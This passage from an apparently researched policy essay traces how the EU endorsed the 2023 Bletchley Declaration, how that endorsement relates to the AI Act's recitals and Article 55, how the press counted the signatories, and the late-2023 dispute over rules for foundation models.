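The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit went further than the Bletchley Declaration. About 20 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared risk thresholds (Stieffatre, 2024, *At AI Seoul Summit, Member States and internet multinationals make safety commitments*). Sixteen companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy models beyond it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations is legal, but its developer has more duties. The EU therefore came to Seoul without a number for deciding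 which models to stop.

The Paris summit largely turned from frontier risk to other subjects. Torchio counted 60 signatories to its statement, which contained no substantial commitments on AI safety. The EU endorsed the statement and so stayed in the dialogue, while the United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, and the United States refused to sign.

Commission President von der Leyen credited past summits with "laying the groundwork for AI safety" and said the Paris summit was about action (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). By action she mostly meant supercomputers, start-ups and a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment. She described the AI Act as a single set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and promised in the same passage to cut red tape.

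### Whether Bletchley changed EU law

There is a good case that the declaration changed nothing in EU law. Talks on the AI Act were well under way before the summit. According to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, the debate on special rules for general-purpose AI began during those talks because such systems had suddenly become popular. Spain's proposal for stricter rules on "high-impact" foundation models also predates the summit. Member states were still in dispute over foundation models later that November, after the EU had endorsed the declaration. The duties in Article 55 came out of this legislative debate and would very likely exist even if the summit had never taken place.

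The argument that the Bletchley Declaration had some influence on the AI Act rests on shared wording. In recital 110, part of the act's explanatory preamble, legislators wrote that "international approaches" had identified certain risks that need attention. The first is "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration uses exactly the same words, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. The recital also lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which are more specific than the declaration's reference to biotechnology.

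The match is too long to be a coincidence. The British draft of 16 October described loss of control quite differently, so the phrase was probably written in the last two weeks before the summit. The AI Act's negotiators had not yet agreed on rules for general-purpose models by then. They most likely took the phrase from the declaration, though Commission officials took part in both negotiations and could have supplied it for both texts.

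The law's definition of high-impact capabilities is weaker evidence. It covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, according to recital 111 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The declaration uses the same verbs for frontier AI, but two groups of drafters could easily have chosen them separately.

A recital imposes no duties, but it helps officials and judges interpret the articles that do. Recital 110 makes it much harder for a developer to argue that "systemic risk", a broad term, does not extend to a model escaping human control. It uses wording that the EU first endorsed at Bletchley.

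## How the EU's endorsement was received in 2023

### The Commission's own account

The Commission's representatives at Bletchley talked mainly about the AI Act. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke on 2 November, the day after the EU endorsed the declaration. The prepared text of her speeches, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), does not mention the declaration, though she may have departed from the text.

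She argued that AI safety should borrow from older technologies. Nuclear physics had led to both energy and the bomb, and she took from it the need for independent scientists who are free to call out risks. In aviation, investigators look into every error and publish the results, and she gave this habit much of the credit for safe air travel. From cybersecurity she took the practice of sharing alerts quickly. She then proposed four "pillars" for managing the risks of very complex AI systems:

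- an independent scientific community with public funding and supercomputers for evaluating AI;
- internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing safety;
- reporting and follow-up of every significant incident that errors or misuse cause;
- an international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers".

The declaration supports a research network and mentions tools for safety testing, so the first two pillars were close to what the EU had just endorsed. The declaration has no scheme for reporting incidents or sending alerts, so on those points von der Leyen was asking the other governments for more than they had agreed to the day before.

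She also said that companies should carry more responsibility as their models become more capable, but that public authorities, which are responsible for citizens' safety, need binding rules and powers to intervene, "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She compared such rules to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road without stopping it. A European AI Office, which the AI Act's negotiators were still discussing, would enforce the rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states and be open to working with the new British and American AI safety institutes.

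The other Commission speaker was Věra Jourová, its vice-president for values and transparency. The Commission had hesitated to attend. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a report that CrackIAS reposted, that officials were "reflecting on potential EU participation".

At the summit, Jourová addressed the debate over whether governments should focus on AI's known harms or on possible existential risks. "I find this a false debate," she said, according to Courthouse News. "Both are necessary and both are possible." She expected that the transparency, accountability, risk management and public oversight governments were introducing for present harms would help with less certain ones later.

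She was blunter about why she came. Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope* quotes her as saying, "I came here to sell our AI Act." She did not expect other countries to copy the whole law, but she wanted some agreement on global rules and wanted democracies to write them.

### Reactions from other governments and the Parliament

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met von der Leyen on the morning of 2 November. The UK government's *PM meeting with European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2023) reports that Sunak welcomed the EU's "support" for the declaration. The word is vaguer than "endorsement" or "signature", but officials were probably just being courteous. The rest of the short notice is about understanding frontier AI, the war in Ukraine and the humanitarian crisis in Gaza.

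The Australian Government also noted the EU's participation, in a photo caption about representatives of "28 countries and the European Union". These mentions are acknowledgements more than reactions, and few people in or outside government commented on the EU's separate endorsement.

Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, spoke of the summit as a British initiative. In *How to govern the unknown*, a GZERO Media interview about the AI Act, she listed it with the American executive order on AI among the steps other nations were taking. She named the G7, the UN and the OECD for further cooperation.

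Jamie Shea, a former NATO official at the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe, wrote a long commentary, *AI regulation*, in the week after the summit. He mentioned von der Leyen among the prominent attendees and described the declaration as a commitment by governments, companies and civil society to keep talking, although no company or civil society group was a party to it.

China attracted much more attention than the EU. Courthouse News called China's signature alongside that of the United States a rare show of unity, and British officials presented it as a success. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) noted that the Chinese vice-minister Wu Zhaohui attended closed-door meetings on the second day of the summit, though the organisers had not publicly acknowledged his presence at the time.

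The EU's endorsement gave reporters much less to write about. The EU had backed the G7's text on AI two days earlier, and all 27 member governments had approved the Bletchley Declaration without a public argument.

### How the press counted the EU

The declaration lists 28 countries and the EU. Reuters's *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) gave the correct count on the day of the declaration's publication. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* gave the same count and printed the full list. The South African site BusinessLIVE ran the Reuters text under the headline *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023), although "scores" suggests at least forty.

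Other writers left the EU out or counted it among the countries. Courthouse News and Gulf Times reported 28 signatories, not including the EU. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* placed the EU "amongst 28 countries and governments". Kreab, a consultancy with a Brussels office, made the same mistake in *EU Insight, 3 November 2023* (2023), which has "28 jurisdictions, including the EU" and so undercounts the countries by one.

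Lawyers tended to put the number of endorsements at 29, including the EU's. Pinsent Masons' *Global powers sign Bletchley declaration on AI safety* correctly counts "29 signatories", though it is debatable whether the parties signed the declaration. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* refers to "29 governments", which is defensible because the declaration's last line extends "governments" to international organisations. The National Law Review wrote "29 nations", which wrongly counts the EU as a nation.

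Two counts were less accurate. ETCentric's *Nations Sign the Bletchley Declaration in Support of Ethical AI* (2023) reported 27 nations, "European Union member states" among them, so readers could easily think all the member states had signed. InCyber's *First international declaration on risks of AI* has "fifty-four countries, including the European Union", without explaining the figure. It may come from taking 28 parties including the EU and replacing the EU with its 27 members, which gives 54 but counts France, Germany and the four other members listed individually twice.

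The Brussels news agency Agence Europe named the EU first in the title of its news brief *EU and some twenty countries adopt Bletchley Declaration* (2023), published on 6 November, five days after the event. "Some twenty" may refer to the 22 listed countries outside the EU, with the six member states counted as part of the Union, or the agency may just have been rounding. It had already published a separate article on von der Leyen's speech, *Artificial intelligence, Ursula von der Leyen highlights issue of responsibility*.

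Most of these writers knew that the EU was on the list, but they differed on whether it was an extra party, one of the countries or a short name for its members. Computer Weekly printed all 29 names but did not explain why the EU was listed alongside six of its own members. The British government's press release did not make the count easier, since its summary was confusing and it also referred to "more than 25 countries".

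### Criticism of the summit, and the EU's replies

Most critics wrote about the summit or the declaration in general, but some of their points are relevant to the EU's endorsement.

Before the summit, more than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". According to Computer Weekly, they complained that large technology companies dominated the event and that it excluded the people AI was most likely to affect, such as workers. The signatories included the European Trade Union Confederation, which represents 45 million members. US Vice President Kamala Harris made a related point in London on 1 November, saying that threats already causing harm "also feel existential" to many people.

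Jourová's "false debate" remark is the EU's best answer to criticism of the summit's choice of subject, but it did not address the complaint about who attended. The declaration covers present harms in a passage on fairness, privacy and bias, and the AI Act was meant to regulate many of those harms. Rashik Parmar, who headed BCS, the British professional body for computing, told ITPro that he was pleased to see disinformation in the text.

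Some commentators thought the voluntary declaration fitted poorly with the EU's plans for a binding law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) observed that the declaration does not call for specific AI regulation, which suited British policy but was "at odds with the EU's approach". In ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Forrester analyst Martha Bennett expected the declaration to have no real impact on regulation, partly because the EU was already working on the AI Act. She also thought the G7's principles and code, which the EU had backed that Monday, had more substance.

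Von der Leyen's speech contains a reply to Taylor Wessing's point, since she wanted binding rules to back up voluntary ones. The European Commission had described the G7 code in much the same way. This position is reasonable because a government can endorse a text that does not call for legislation and still legislate, and the declaration leaves room for national laws. Bennett's criticism is harder to answer because there is little sign that the declaration changed EU law, apart from some wording in the AI Act's preamble.

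Reporters also saw the summit as a contest over who would lead on AI. In the Gulf Times article, attendees said the United States, the EU and China had each tried to assert their dominance. It also contrasted Britain's "light-touch" approach with the AI Act. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* counted Britain's place outside the larger trading bloc as a weakness. By December, UKTN's *Is the UK falling behind on AI regulation?* (2023) was suggesting that progress elsewhere might defeat Sunak's ambitions.

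Jourová had said openly that she came to promote the EU's law, so the EU could hardly deny that it was competing. Von der Leyen's offer to work with the British and American institutes partly answered the claim that it was. The EU could share research on testing with Britain while hoping that other countries would prefer the EU's rules.

Open Future's *AI governance* made a narrower criticism about funding, calling it "concerning and puzzling" that the EU had not matched British and American pledges at the summit to invest in public computing. Von der Leyen had told the summit that the EU had built the world's largest public network of supercomputers, and that start-ups and testers could already use Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. That is a fair defence of the EU's existing resources, but Open Future wanted a new commitment.

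Shea had a similar worry about industry. He thought the EU would have more influence on American policy if it had its own AI companies and venture capital, and that it must not be "simply the regulator" of American technology. French Economy Minister Bruno Le Maire also warned at the time of the summit against leaving all the technology and skills in a single country.

### The dispute over foundation models

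In a reported joint paper later that November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other AI products. Von der Leyen had promoted rules of this kind at Bletchley. All three countries were parties to the declaration in their own right and had voted for the EU to endorse it.

On 27 November, Meyer (2023) described the AI Act as "faltering in the home stretch" in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* and pointed to the EU's three biggest economies. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reported their resistance in *AI View* (2023) the next day. Negotiators hoped to finish at the trilogue on 6 December. According to Slaughter and May's *AI update*, headlines suggested that the disagreement over foundation models could prevent a deal before Christmas.

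The Parliament's side had shown little willingness to drop the rules. In Axios' *An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington* (September 2023), the lawmaker said the EU "simply cannot afford not to bring in regulation" for foundation models and generative AI, whether the big companies liked it or not.

The Bletchley Declaration did not settle the argument over special rules for frontier developers. Its clause on these developers' responsibility supports the case for such rules, but the declaration also says countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, and it does not require the rules to be binding. France, Germany and Italy could therefore oppose such rules without contradicting anything they had accepted on 1 November. Their position differed much more from von der Leyen's speech than from the declaration.

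The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Breton (2023) said in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* that the final round lasted 37 hours. UKTN reported that the agreement included transparency requirements for large language models, and Article 55 of the finished law sets stricter duties for the most capable models. The three governments had failed to keep binding rules for foundation models out of the AI Act.
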